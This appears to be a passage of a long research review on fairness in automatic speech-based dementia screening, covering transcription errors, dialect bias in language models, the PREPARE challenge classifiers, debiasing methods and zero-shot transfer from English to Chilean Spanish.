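Speech recognisers often drop hesitations because many are trained on tidied transcripts, such as subtitles, that omit them. If a patient says "the, um, the boy, the boy is getting the, the thing," the transcript may read "The boy is getting the thing." It keeps the vague word "thing" but loses the evidence that the patient struggled to find a better one. If a classifier counts hesitations as a sign of illness, losing them would also lower a healthy second-language speaker's risk score, which can partly offset other recognition errors that raise it.

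Invented words are rarer than misrecognized ones but more serious. In a 2024 study of Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the transcribed clips contained whole phrases nobody had said. These phrases were more common for speakers who paused for a long time. Patients with dementia pause a lot, but so do healthy people searching for a word in a second language.

Missing words can have a surprisingly large effect near a cutoff. Suppose healthy people name 18 animals on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a clinic flags scores below 10.5. If an examiner counts every animal, about 7% of healthy people fall below that line. Now suppose software does the counting and recognises each animal with probability *p*. A person who says *n* animals gets an average score of *np*, and the spread of scores across the group has a standard deviation of

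√(25*p*² + 18*p*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.9, the average falls to 16.2 and the test flags about 11% of healthy people. With *p* = 0.75, the average is 13.5 and the test flags about 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two groups with the same fluency can have very different false alarm rates if the software recognizes one group's words less accurately. New norms based on automatic counts would correct the average for the group that supplied the counts, but would still be wrong for a group whose words the software recognizes less accurately.

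Words missed by a speech recogniser can also affect a classifier that doesn't count animal names. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (2025) correctly classified up to 73% of people in the ADReSS competition data from word counts and age alone, close to the 75% that the organisers' own simple classifier achieved with full transcripts. A recogniser that drops one word in ten would therefore alter one of a classifier's most useful inputs.

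A classifier could learn to treat transcription errors as a symptom. Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with patients' speech, so their automatic transcripts contain more odd words and broken phrases. Using these errors may improve the classifier's accuracy if all the speakers have similar accents, but it could then mistake a healthy person for a patient if the software handles their accent badly. Training on human transcripts would remove this false clue, but the classifier would still have to work with automatic transcripts in a clinic. This mechanism is plausible, though neither *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* nor the Whisper study of people with dementia shows that it has caused misdiagnoses.

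A clinician who reads the transcript might not correct the mistake. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), viewers watched speakers with either accurate or faulty automatic subtitles. They judged speakers with faulty subtitles less clear and less knowledgeable. Their average rating of the content fell from 4.26 to 3.80 for speakers of standard American English and from 4.21 to 3.87 for speakers with other accents. The viewers did not penalise either group significantly more for the errors. But if software makes more errors with some accents, people with those accents will be penalised more often.

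### What a correct transcript still carries

Better transcription can't remove every accent-related gap in results, because people with different accents often use different words. In Sheffield and Bradford, word error rates did not differ significantly between monolingual and multilingual speakers, yet the word-based classifiers produced far more false alarms for the multilingual group.

A classifier can flag only one of two equally healthy people even if both transcripts are perfect. Suppose each missing picture detail adds 0.15 to the sum *z* that logistic regression converts to a probability. A healthy native speaker has an estimated risk of 10%, so *z* is about −2.2. An equally healthy second-language speaker leaves out four more details because the English words don't come to mind, which raises *z* to about −1.6 and the estimated risk to 17%. With a threshold of 15%, the classifier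 flags only the second-language speaker.

Grammar and dialect can have a similar effect on general-purpose language models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Models rated the author's traits from each tweet separately or from both together. As the title indicates, the bias was stronger when the models compared the tweets. The models received only text, so neither pronunciation nor transcription could have caused the bias. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) also describes research in which language models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes.

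These findings matter for cognitive testing because a developer can now score a patient's answer by giving a general-purpose model the transcript, scoring rules and perhaps some sample answers. If the samples all come from well-educated native speakers, the model has to compare the patient's answer directly with theirs. This is closer to the tweet experiment's side-by-side condition than to a separate rating, so the samples might increase dialect bias, although the experiment didn't test this.

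Hedging may also bias a model's ratings. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests whether language models score interview answers differently because of phrases such as "I think". In the Brazilian study of storytelling, healthy people who seldom read or wrote made more comments such as "I don't know what this is". A model that treated such comments as signs of confusion would lower these people's scores for a habit of speech.

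A language model could also reduce some of the bias in conventional scoring. It could credit an accurate detail that isn't on the scoring list, or not penalise a missing plural ending that is normal in the speaker's dialect. How reliably it does this will depend on the model and the instructions. High overall agreement with human scorers wouldn't show that it is reliable, because the humans may share the bias and a few second-language speakers have little effect on an average.

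The tweet and interview studies did not have models score cognitive tests. The paired Mistral models in the Pitt research classified picture descriptions, but that work did not report errors by schooling, dialect or first language. *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* calls for this kind of error analysis by group.

A direct test could start with picture descriptions from healthy multilingual and monolingual people. Researchers could re-record each description in both a local and a foreign accent, keeping the original words and pauses, and run all four combinations through the same classifier. If false alarms depended on the wording, better speech recognition would do little to reduce them. If they depended on the accent, the developer would need to check whether the fault lay in the transcript or in the acoustic features. The re-recordings would need to keep the pauses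 because hesitation is one of the signs the classifier uses to detect disease.

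## Education and language gaps in the PREPARE challenge models

*The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of two dementia classifiers across age, sex, education and language, then tested ten ways to reduce the differences between groups. Before any correction, both classifiers did badly for Spanish speakers, people over 80 and people with graduate degrees. The result for graduates is surprising because people with little schooling get most of the false alarms on paper tests. The graduate result depends partly on how the team measured errors and partly on what the recordings contain.

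### Thirty seconds of speech from 2,058 people

The recordings come from PREPARE, a prize competition of the US National Institute on Aging. DrivenData's *PREPARE Challenge*, the organisers' description of the speech track, lists 2,058 people from several earlier studies, with clips from ten collections. About 80% spoke English (1,655), 17.5% Spanish (360) and 2% Mandarin (43). There were 1,140 healthy people, 268 with MCI and 650 with a more advanced diagnosis. Haghbin and colleagues call this last group Alzheimer's disease, but it also includes primary progressive aphasia, a form of dementia that begins with the loss of language.

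Each clip lasts at most 30 seconds, with other speakers' interruptions mostly cut out. Most picture descriptions take longer, so many clips contain only part of an answer, and slow speakers fit in fewer details than fast ones. This could disadvantage healthy people with little schooling, who spoke more slowly in the Hong Kong and Italian studies.

According to DrivenData, the original studies based their diagnoses on interviews, cognitive tests and language tasks, including verbal fluency, picture description and story recall. Schooling may therefore have influenced the diagnostic labels, but all the error rates below are calculated as if those labels were correct.

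The clips also contain clues to which study they came from. Wetstone, in *Meet the winners of Phase 2 of the PREPARE Challenge*, reports that the second-placed team mapped the transcripts by meaning and found five clusters. Two were Spanish and one was Mandarin. The other two contained many English speakers, in one cluster talking to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and in the other describing the overflowing sink in the Cookie Theft picture. A program that can recognise a clip's cluster can probably narrow down its source study. If that study recruited mostly patients, the program can guess the diagnosis without detecting any sign of illness.

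### How the two classifiers work

The first classifier, SpeechCARE, came fourth of 67 teams on the competition's accuracy score. It transcribes each clip with Whisper, and a language model trained on text in 75 languages turns the transcript into a list of numbers. Separately, an audio network processes the sound in five-second pieces, which a smaller network condenses into a second list. Each list yields a score for each of the three classes: healthy, MCI and Alzheimer's. SpeechCARE then combines the two sets of scores:

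probabilities = softmax(*wT* + (1 − *w*)*S*),

where *T* holds the scores from the transcript, *S* holds the scores from the sound, and softmax converts the result into three probabilities that add up to 1. The weight *w* varies from clip to clip, because another small network sets it according to what the clip contains. On average, the transcript had a weight of 53%.

The second classifier adapts a medium-sized version of Whisper, which has an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that normally writes out the words. The team left most of Whisper unchanged, added small trainable parts to the top layers of both halves, and used the combined output to predict the diagnosis. The encoder's output had the same weight, about 62%, for every speaker.

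Both classifiers had an F1 score of 0.71, and their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88. In an earlier report on SpeechCARE, *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge*, the same Columbia University group (Zolnoori, Azadmaleki and colleagues, 2025) used a form of F1 that equals the share of people classified correctly. If they calculated F1 the same way in the later study, each classifier was right about 71% of the time. By comparison, calling everyone healthy would be right 55% of the time.

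### An average that mixes false alarms and missed patients

Haghbin and colleagues mainly compare groups by what they call the true positive rate. In a test with two outcomes, that would be the sensitivity. With three classes, the team calculated a rate for each one, including "healthy", and averaged them:

average recall = (*H* + *M* + *A*) / 3,

where *H* is the share of healthy people whom the classifier labels healthy, *M* is the share of people with MCI whom it labels MCI, and *A* is the same for Alzheimer's. A program that called everyone healthy would score 33%.

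Both models had lower average recall for Spanish speakers than for English speakers, at 44.5% versus 57.0% in SpeechCARE and 47.9% versus 62.3% in the Whisper-based model. For people over 80, both models scored about 46%, compared with roughly 77% to 83% for younger people. Graduates had the lowest average of the four education levels in both models, at 45.8% in SpeechCARE and 43.8% in the Whisper-based model. Men and women differed by less than half a point.

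A low average doesn't by itself mean that a classifier missed patients. The two groups in this invented example have the same average recall:

| Invented group | Healthy people labelled healthy | MCI labelled MCI | Alzheimer's labelled Alzheimer's | Average recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 60% | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In the first group, 10% of healthy people get a false alarm, compared with 40% in the second. Confusing MCI with Alzheimer's also lowers the average, although a clinic would follow up the patient in either case. The study's average false positive rate has a similar problem because it counts patients whom the classifier wrongly labels healthy as false positives for the "healthy" class.

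Averages of this kind can be higher for the group that a test is biased against. In the invented MMSE example from earlier, a cutoff of 24 correctly classified 84% of healthy people with little schooling and detected 91% of the patients, for an average of 87.5%. Among people with much schooling, it correctly classified 99% of healthy people and detected 63% of the patients, for an average of 81%. The better-educated group has the lower average, yet nearly all the false alarms are among people with little schooling. The low averages for graduates in PREPARE are therefore compatible with the familiar bias against people with little schooling.

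SpeechCARE scored low for people over 80 largely because it recognised only 12.2% of those with MCI. This and the group's other MCI percentages fit a set of 18 people whom the team classified in each of five training runs, so the classifier recognised about two of the 18 per run on average. For the group's overall figure to reach 46.2%, recall for the other two classes must have averaged about 63%.

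The evidence about graduates is less complete. The team plotted graduates' results for each diagnostic class and reports that they had lower average recall and higher average false positive rates in both models. When the team later added synthetic recordings of graduates to SpeechCARE's training data, graduates' average recall rose mainly because the model recognised more MCI, so unrecognised MCI was probably a large part of the problem. Highly educated people with MCI may still speak well enough to seem healthy, as some do on paper tests. But SpeechCARE could also have mistaken their MCI for Alzheimer's, which would lower average recall just as much even though the model had detected that they were ill.

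The team suggests a simpler explanation, that the data contain few graduates. About 236 people had a recorded graduate education, so a test set with a fifth of the participants would include about 47. If MCI was as common among those 47 as in the whole dataset, about six would have it. Recognising one more of the six would raise the graduates' MCI recall by 17 percentage points and their average by nearly 6.

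### Diagnoses and tasks tied to language

All 43 Mandarin speakers in the training and test data had MCI. Both classifiers learned to label Mandarin speech as MCI, which counted as nearly perfect performance on the test data. They would almost certainly misclassify a healthy Mandarin speaker as having MCI.

This shortcut also makes the classifiers look better at detecting MCI in general, because Mandarin speakers make up 16% of the MCI cases. If a classifier recognised every Mandarin speaker with MCI and 30% of the other MCI patients, its overall MCI recall would be 41%.

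The Mandarin transcripts were hardly accurate enough to support a real judgement about the speakers. When the team checked samples of Whisper's output, the word error rate was 0.13 for English, 0.35 for Spanish and 0.86 for Mandarin. One can learn little about how someone uses words from a transcript with that many errors, but it may still be enough to identify the language. The Mandarin figure is very uncertain because it comes from nine recordings, and the 2025 report gives 0.32. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so part of the difference may come from how the team divided the text into words.

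To test whether the models could learn to distinguish healthy Mandarin speakers from patients, Haghbin and colleagues trained them further on a separate collection of picture descriptions by 40 healthy people and 47 with MCI. Both models then had an F1 score of about 0.83 on only 19 new speakers, with a margin of at least 0.10 either way. The result suggests that the models can learn from suitable Mandarin recordings, but it doesn't make the original versions any safer for healthy Mandarin speakers.

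More than 90% of the Spanish recordings are of people reading sentences aloud, while the English recordings include many picture descriptions and stories. A transcript of someone reading aloud shows little about how that person uses language. The team thinks this explains the Spanish speakers' lower scores better than the language itself does.

According to Zolnoori and colleagues, Spanish speakers had the most false negatives, meaning patients whom SpeechCARE labelled healthy. In Sheffield and Bradford, by contrast, classifiers flagged too many healthy multilingual speakers. Presumably most of the Spanish speakers in PREPARE were reading in their first language, and their recordings may have contained too few signs of disease. A comparison with English speakers who also read sentences aloud would help separate the effect of the task from that of the language.

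Education data were missing for 35% of participants. The team filled in the missing values with a statistical model that estimated each person's education from age, sex and language. For example, if older Spanish-speaking women tended to have little schooling, the model would tend to assign little schooling to those whose education was missing. So for about a third of participants, a comparison by education is really a comparison by age, sex and language. Wrong estimates would also put people in the wrong education group, which tends to hide real differences between groups.

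### Adding synthetic voices

The first set of remedies gives the classifier more training recordings from groups that are rare or often misclassified. The simplest methods alter existing clips by shifting them in time or blanking out a short stretch of sound or a band of frequencies. Haghbin and colleagues also trained a language model to write new transcripts for a given diagnosis, age, sex, education and language. Speech software then read the transcripts aloud in a voice copied from a real participant with the same diagnosis.

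Another method, voice conversion, keeps a person's words but changes the voice to sound like someone else's. The team paired speakers whose voices differed as much as possible on three acoustic measurements. It chose these measurements because earlier work had linked them closely to cognitive test scores. This pairing could give a healthy woman's recording the voice of a man with Alzheimer's disease, and the copy might then acquire some acoustic signs of the disease while keeping the label "healthy". The team describes matching voices by diagnosis for the synthetic transcripts, but not for voice conversion.

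Voice conversion raised SpeechCARE's average recall for people over 80 from 46.2% to about 50%. Its MCI recall in this group rose from 12.2% to 32.2%, or from about two of the 18 patients to nearly six. That improvement alone would have raised the average by 6.7 points, but the average rose by only 3.8, so recall must have fallen for healthy people, people with Alzheimer's, or both.

After this training, SpeechCARE relied more on words, whose average weight rose from 53% to 77%. The Whisper-based model couldn't adapt its weights to each clip. Voice conversion lowered that model's average for graduates from 43.8% to 40.7%. None of the methods that added recordings helped Spanish speakers, and copying recordings of people reading sentences doesn't add any other kind of speech.

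### Reweighting the people already in the data

Reweighting adds no recordings. It makes errors on some people count more during training. The usual formula for a person's weight is

weight = (*G* × *D*) / (*N* × *B*),

where *N* is the total number of people, *G* is the number in the person's group, *D* is the number with the person's diagnosis, and *B* is the number with both. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are over 80 and 150 have MCI. If age and diagnosis were unrelated, 45 people would have both. If there are only 30, each of them gets a weight of 45/30, or 1.5.

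Based on the counts for the whole dataset, this method would give each Mandarin speaker with MCI a weight of 268/2,058, or 0.13. This weakens the false link between Mandarin and MCI but can't remove it, because the dataset has no healthy Mandarin speakers whose weights could be raised.

Reweighting gave the most consistent improvements in the study. For people over 80, average recall rose to 59.4% in SpeechCARE and 55.1% in the Whisper-based model. For graduates, it rose to 53.2% and 49.4%. The team also tried a version that repeatedly updates the weights during training, but it was not among the best performers. It weights each person by 1 divided by the current recall for their group and diagnosis, so someone whose group and diagnosis had a recall of 12% would count 8.3 times as much as someone whose group and diagnosis had a recall of 100%.

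### Hiding the group from the classifier

In adversarial training, a second network tries to guess a speaker's group, such as age band or education level, from the classifier's internal numbers. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise

diagnosis error − *λ* × group-guessing error.

Subtracting the second term rewards the classifier for making the group hard to guess. The constant *λ* sets the weight of this goal relative to getting the diagnosis right. The team tried values from 0.025 to 0.3 and chose 0.05.

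The gaps between groups changed little. SpeechCARE shifted some weight from words to sound, probably because words reveal more about a person's age and language. But hiding a person's group is difficult when it is closely tied to the diagnosis. Age is a risk factor for dementia, so removing every trace of age from the numbers may also remove signs of disease.

### A Spanish text model and separate thresholds

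The SpeechCARE team also tried replacing the multilingual text model with one trained only on Spanish whenever the speaker used Spanish. Average recall for Spanish speakers rose from 44.5% to 53.3%. The recordings and the task didn't change, so sentence reading can't explain all of the original gap. The multilingual model may have handled Spanish poorly. The Spanish model may also have benefited from learning only from Spanish recordings, because the much larger number of English ones could have taught it patterns that didn't apply. The test included only 79 Spanish speakers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

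The last remedy leaves the classifier alone and changes how its probabilities become diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the team looked for thresholds that would minimise

Σ (|*R*ₐ − *R*| + |*F*ₐ − *F*|),

where *R*ₐ and *F*ₐ are the recall and false positive rate in group *a*, and *R* and *F* are the averages across groups. This is the idea behind separate MMSE cutoffs for different levels of schooling, and it involves a similar tradeoff. In the Whisper-based model, average recall for people over 80 rose to 59.3%, but for people aged 46 to 65 it fell to 68.3%. Spanish speakers saw no measurable change, and graduates did worse in SpeechCARE.

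The disappointing result for graduates may be due to the small amount of data. The team set the thresholds using 329 people held back from training. About 38 of these would have been graduates, perhaps five of them with MCI, and a threshold based on five people depends largely on chance. A clinic would also have to know each patient's education before it could choose the threshold. That could be a problem for Zolnoori's plan, in *Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* (2026), to screen people using their routine conversations with home-visit nurses.

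### Higher scores and wider gaps

The best results for SpeechCARE came from combining voice conversion for people over 80 with reweighting by age. For the Whisper-based model, reweighting by language worked best on its own.

| Average recall | SpeechCARE, before | SpeechCARE, after | Whisper-based, before | Whisper-based, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English speakers | 57.0% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
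| Spanish speakers | 44.5% | 43.2% | 47.9% | 53.6% |
| People over 80 | 46.2% | 61.4% | 46.5% | 57.8% |
| Graduates | 45.8% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 50.9% |
| Women | 57.7% | 69.9% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Men | 57.2% | 62.3% | 60.4% | 62.5% |

Haghbin and colleagues describe these as the strongest reductions in unfairness. That is true for age and, in SpeechCARE, for education, where the rate for graduates came close to the 63% to 68% for other education levels. But equal opportunity requires equal rates across groups, and some gaps grew. SpeechCARE's gap between English and Spanish speakers widened from 12 points to 23 because only English speakers improved. In the Whisper-based model, both groups improved by similar amounts, so the gap stayed at about 14 points. Men and women had almost identical scores before the changes, but afterwards women were ahead by 8 points in SpeechCARE and 6 in the Whisper-based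 model.

The combined version of SpeechCARE didn't include the Spanish text model, the one remedy that had clearly helped Spanish speakers in SpeechCARE.

The improvement for graduates is also odd, because both parts of the SpeechCARE combination were aimed at age, yet they helped graduates more than the methods the team had applied to education. Perhaps many of the misclassified graduates were over 80. Chance could also account for much of the improvement. If about six graduates in the test had MCI, recognising three more of them would raise the average from 45.8% to 62.4%. The study's 95% intervals don't reflect this uncertainty, because they measure how much results varied when the team retrained the same model five times and tested it on the same people. The team also compared many methods and reported the best of each kind, which favours methods that happened to suit these test speakers.

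### Why the 2025 report found fewer gaps

In November 2025, Zolnoori and colleagues reported no significant bias by age, sex or education in SpeechCARE, except for people over 80. Two months later, the same group used the same recordings and described graduates as a disadvantaged group. The two reports mostly agree about language, since the group had also found problems for Spanish and Mandarin speakers in the earlier one and attributed them to the data.

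One likely reason for the difference is that even a sizeable gap may not be statistically significant when the test includes few graduates. Suppose a classifier is right for 46% of 47 graduates and 60% of the other 365 people in the test. The gap is 14 points, but its 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way, so it wouldn't be significant. Averages over three classes are even less precise, because some of the classes contain very few graduates. The earlier report could therefore have found no significant education gap even if its figures were similar to the later ones. Failing to find a gap with so few graduates is weak evidence that none exists.

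The classifiers also differed. The 2025 version used the speaker's age as a third input alongside words and sound, which raised its F1 score from 0.705 to 0.721. Adding education instead of age lowered the score to 0.692, perhaps because many of the education values were guesses. The 2025 training data also included clinicians' speech where it was available, while the later study extracted the patients' speech. A classifier could use the clinicians' prompts to identify which study a clip came from.

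The thresholds may matter more, because MCI makes up only 13% of the dataset and a classifier that picks the most probable diagnosis will rarely choose it. The 2025 team adjusted its thresholds and reported detecting 73% of people with MCI when comparing them with healthy controls, though only 54% of the people it labelled MCI had it. MCI counts for a third of average recall, so adjusting thresholds can change the gaps between groups even if what the classifier has learned about speech stays the same. The reports also used somewhat different measures of fairness. The earlier one combined equal opportunity with average odds, which merges differences in true and false positive rates into one number.

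The two reports' findings on remedies are also nearly opposite. In 2025, blanking out bands of frequencies worked better than voice conversion, and reweighting and adversarial training brought no improvement. In 2026, voice conversion was usually the best way to add recordings to SpeechCARE's training data, and reweighting was the most reliable remedy overall. The rankings differed even though the same group studied the same 2,058 people, so a developer with different recordings can't assume that either will hold.

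Other researchers can check the results because TalkBank's *DementiaBank DrivenData Challenge* page still offers the recordings for research. They could start by excluding anyone whose education level was guessed, then reporting how many healthy people the classifiers flagged and how many patients they labelled healthy at each level of schooling.

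## An English-trained classifier applied to Spanish speakers in Chile

In the PREPARE data, most Spanish speakers read sentences aloud while many English speakers described pictures, so the effects of language and task were hard to separate. Pérez-Toro, Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia*, used the same task for both languages. They trained a classifier on English speakers from the Pitt corpus, the American recordings from the 1980s, and tested it on 94 Spanish speakers in Chile who had described the same Cookie Theft picture. The classifier was trained on no Spanish recordings, an approach known as zero-shot transfer. Timing measurements worked almost as well in Spanish as in English, but word-choice measurements worked much worse.

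### Pauses and nouns

To measure timing, the software divided each recording into 25-millisecond slices and counted the quiet ones as pauses. In a 60-second description with 18 seconds of silence, pauses take up 30% of the time. The software also matched the sound to the transcript to measure how long each word lasted, separately for content words, such as "cookie", and stop words, the short grammatical words such as "the" and "and". People with Alzheimer's disease tend to pause for longer and stretch their syllables, probably while searching for a word.

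The word-choice measurements came from the transcript. Some were the shares of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Others measured how precise the words were, using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. "Bulldog" is further down the tree than "animal", so it counts as more precise. The team also measured the distance in meaning between successive words, which is smaller for "cookie" and "jar" than for "cookie" and "curtain". In earlier studies, patients used less precise words than healthy people, and the distances between their successive words varied more.

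The classifier combined decision trees with a small neural network. A decision tree classifies a speaker through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether pauses take up more than a quarter of the recording. The English data came from 58 patients and 59 healthy people. The team trained the classifier on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest, then applied it to 47 patients and 47 healthy people in Chile.

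| | Timing | Word choice | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, English speakers | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| AUC, Spanish speakers | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with MMSE, English-speaking patients | 0.43 | 0.27 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Correlation with MMSE, Spanish-speaking patients | 0.39 | −0.31 (borderline) | 0.04 (not significant) |

The three English AUCs did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with only about 23 people in the test. In Spanish, timing did significantly better than word choice or the combination.

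The correlations show how closely MMSE scores predicted from speech followed the patients' real scores. The negative correlation means the program tended to predict higher scores for Chilean patients who had scored lower. This may be chance, but the program could also have learned to rely on a speech feature that goes with lower scores in English but higher scores in Spanish.

Timing helped to rank the Chilean patients by severity, but even the predictions based on timing were too inaccurate for a clinic to estimate a particular patient's score. Their typical error was 6.2 points. Giving every patient the Chilean average would have produced a typical error of only 3.9 points, which was the standard deviation of the patients' scores.

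### Why word choice may not transfer

Grammar alone can change some measurements, such as the share of words that are nouns. "She is washing the dishes" has one noun in five words, or 20%. Spanish speakers usually leave out the pronoun and say "Está lavando los platos", which has one noun in four words, or 25%. Two healthy people who notice the same thing in the picture therefore get different scores. Some signs of disease may also reverse between languages. Pérez-Toro and colleagues cite research in which English-speaking patients used too many pronouns and Bengali-speaking patients used too few.

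The tools may also behave differently in the two languages. The team measured distances in meaning with separate English and Spanish models trained on different texts, so the same distance may not mean the same thing in both. WordNet began as an English database, and any error in linking a Spanish word to one of its concepts would change that word's precision score.

Word choice can still be a good sign of disease within a single language. *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German* reports about 91% accuracy from seven language measures. Training and testing were both in German, and patients and controls were matched for education. Some word-based measures may also transfer between languages better than others. *Language Abnormalities in Alzheimer's Disease Arise from Reduced Informativeness* compared English and Persian speakers and traces the abnormalities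 to a general loss of information rather than to the grammar of either language.

It is harder to explain why adding word choice to timing lowered the Spanish AUC from 0.75 to 0.65. Suppose two scores are unrelated within each group and count equally. Their combined AUC should then be

Φ((*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is again the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the values at which Φ equals each score's own AUC. For the English speakers this gives 0.88, exactly what the team found. For the Spanish speakers it gives 0.77, slightly better than timing alone. So the weakness of the word-choice measurements can't by itself account for the drop.

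A likelier explanation is that the combined classifier had learned rules that depended on both kinds of measurement together. For example, it might have treated long pauses as a warning only when the words were also imprecise. If the precision scores mean something different in Spanish, a rule like that wastes the timing information too. The study didn't test this.

### How secure the timing result is

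Pérez-Toro and colleagues repeated the Spanish test with a support vector machine, a more common kind of classifier that the Sheffield team also used. The result reversed, with word choice reaching an AUC of 0.60 and timing at most 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. None of the new MMSE predictions correlated significantly with the real scores. The paper reports these results briefly and does not discuss them, but they are the best reason to doubt its main finding. If timing carried a strong sign of disease that was the same in both languages, a standard classifier should have picked up at least some of it.

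The team also chose its settings in a way that favours a good result. It tried 24 combinations of the number and depth of the trees and reported the ones with the best AUCs across the English and Spanish tests. A developer moving to a new language couldn't do this without already knowing which of the new speakers are ill. With 47 people in each group, the AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.10.

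An earlier version of the study, *A cross‐linguistic test of automated speech and language analysis* (Perez‐Toro, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), reported similar AUCs in 39 Chileans: 0.79 for timing, 0.60 for vocabulary and 0.66 for both together. Many of the same people may have taken part in both versions, so the earlier results are not independent confirmation.

The AUCs also don't show how many healthy Chileans the classifier would flag. If local speech habits raised everyone's score in Chile by half a standard deviation, a threshold that flags 10% of healthy Americans would flag 22% of healthy Chileans. The paper gives AUCs and plots the classifier's scores but doesn't state a false alarm rate for the Chileans. The missing rate matters in practice because the team has already built its method into a speech-testing app that several clinics use.

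### Matched for schooling, but only among the educated

The researchers started with 440 people. They removed 56 because of faulty recordings or missing information, and another 173 to make the groups similar in age, sex and education. After these exclusions, the four groups averaged between 13.3 and 14.5 years of schooling.

This matching removed a weakness of most Pitt classifiers. The American patients had slightly more schooling than the healthy Americans (13.8 years versus 13.5), so the classifier couldn't improve its results by treating signs of little schooling as signs of disease. The Chilean patients had 1.2 years less schooling than the healthy Chileans, but distinguishing the two groups by schooling alone would give an AUC of only about 0.58.

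Age was less well matched. The Chilean patients averaged 70 years and the healthy Chileans 64, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If ages follow a bell curve, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.62. Older people tend to speak more slowly, so age may account for part of the timing result. But the Chilean patients had milder impairment than the American ones (average MMSE scores of 22 and 20, respectively), which would have made them harder to detect.

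Matching also removed most of the people with little schooling. If years of schooling among the 47 healthy Chileans follow a bell curve, only about two had fewer than eight years. The study therefore separates the effects of language and schooling fairly well, but it can't show how well the classifier works for people who left school early. The team also had no information about the quality of anyone's education.

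Speech timing is unlikely to be a neutral measure for people with little schooling. In both the Hong Kong and the Italian norms, healthy people with less schooling spoke more slowly. Garcia (2026), in *Speech timing metrics as cross‐linguistic markers of Alzheimer's and cognitive decline*, found that timing measures correlated with Portuguese-speaking Brazilian patients' ratings of their own reading ability (−0.52). This result fits the concern that timing partly reflects literacy, although the published significance level implies fewer than 20 patients, and disease may have affected both their reading and their speech. A classifier could work equally well for educated people in Pittsburgh and Santiago and still wrongly flag healthy Chileans with four years of schooling.

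The Chileans were also speaking their first language. A healthy Chilean immigrant who takes the test in English will probably pause to find words, and a classifier that relies on pauses may count those pauses as a sign of disease.

Differences in recording are a smaller problem for the main comparison. The Chilean team used laptops with noise-cancelling microphones in a quiet room, so any background noise that helped to identify patients in the old American recordings would have been little use in Santiago. Poor sound also can't easily explain why word choice transferred badly, because people had transcribed the English recordings and corrected the Spanish transcripts. But the best Spanish timing result depended on the duration of stop words, which the software located using the corrected transcripts. A fully automatic version would have to recognise short unstressed words such as "el" and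 "y", which are easy to miss.

### Does timing hold up in other languages?

Researchers have built several multilingual collections to study this kind of transfer, but they differ in what they can test.

| Data set | Speakers | Task | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADReSS-M | 237 English recordings for training, 46 Greek speakers for testing | One picture, different in each language | Moving from one language to another |
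| TAUKADIAL | 169 English and Mandarin speakers | Three pictures, different in each language | Detecting MCI with both languages in training |
| MultiConAD | 16 collections in English, Spanish, Chinese and Greek | Pictures, stories, fluency, reading and conversation | Comparing separate and pooled training |

ADReSS-M is the closest comparison to the Chilean study. The English speakers described the Cookie Theft picture, and the Greek speakers described a photograph of a lion and a cub eating. *An Overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team, out of 24, classified 87% of the Greek speakers correctly using acoustic features and disfluencies such as pauses. Another team translated the Greek speech into English and analysed the text, which gave an F1 score of only 0.55. The different picture must have contributed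 to that low score, since a text classifier trained on descriptions of cookies and a sink is poorly suited to descriptions of lions.

The Greek result supports timing, but differences in schooling may have contributed, because the organisers had matched the English speakers only for age and sex. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The structure of spontaneous speech changes in Alzheimer’s disease*, report that the English-speaking controls averaged 14.0 years of schooling and the patients 12.0, while the Greek averages were 12.0 and 9.5. A program that learned from the English speakers to associate less schooling with disease would often have been right about the Greek speakers too, and schooling alone would give a Greek AUC of about 0.67. The second-placed entry, described in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Alzheimer's Detection From Spontaneous Speech* (Tamm, Vandenberghe and Van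 hamme, 2023), used education as an input. It classified 38 of the 46 Greek speakers correctly, two fewer than the winner.

An English–French comparison points the other way. *Language Impairment in Alzheimer's Disease* (Lindsay, Tröger and König, 2021) looked for features that differed significantly between patients and healthy people in both languages. Measures of meaning generalised best, and no measure of the sound of speech differed significantly in both. There were only 22 French patients, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Its measures of meaning also differed from those tested in Chile. They included how much of the picture's content people mentioned, which is easier to compare across languages when everyone sees the same picture. But healthy people with little schooling also mention less content, so a measure can transfer well between languages and still be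 biased by education.

The broadest evidence for timing comes from Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks*. They analysed five data sets in English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese, including the Mandarin half of TAUKADIAL. Timing features were useful in all five, and average pause length was among the 20 most important features in four. Speaking speed was less useful when people talked freely or recalled their own lives, because their choice of topic affected their pace.

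The team trained a new classifier for each data set, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.79. The results therefore show that pauses are worth measuring in several languages, but not that the same pause length should count as a warning in each. In Garcia's study, timing correlated closely with cognitive scores among Kiswahili speakers in Kenya (0.73), but that analysis also did not apply a classifier trained in another language.

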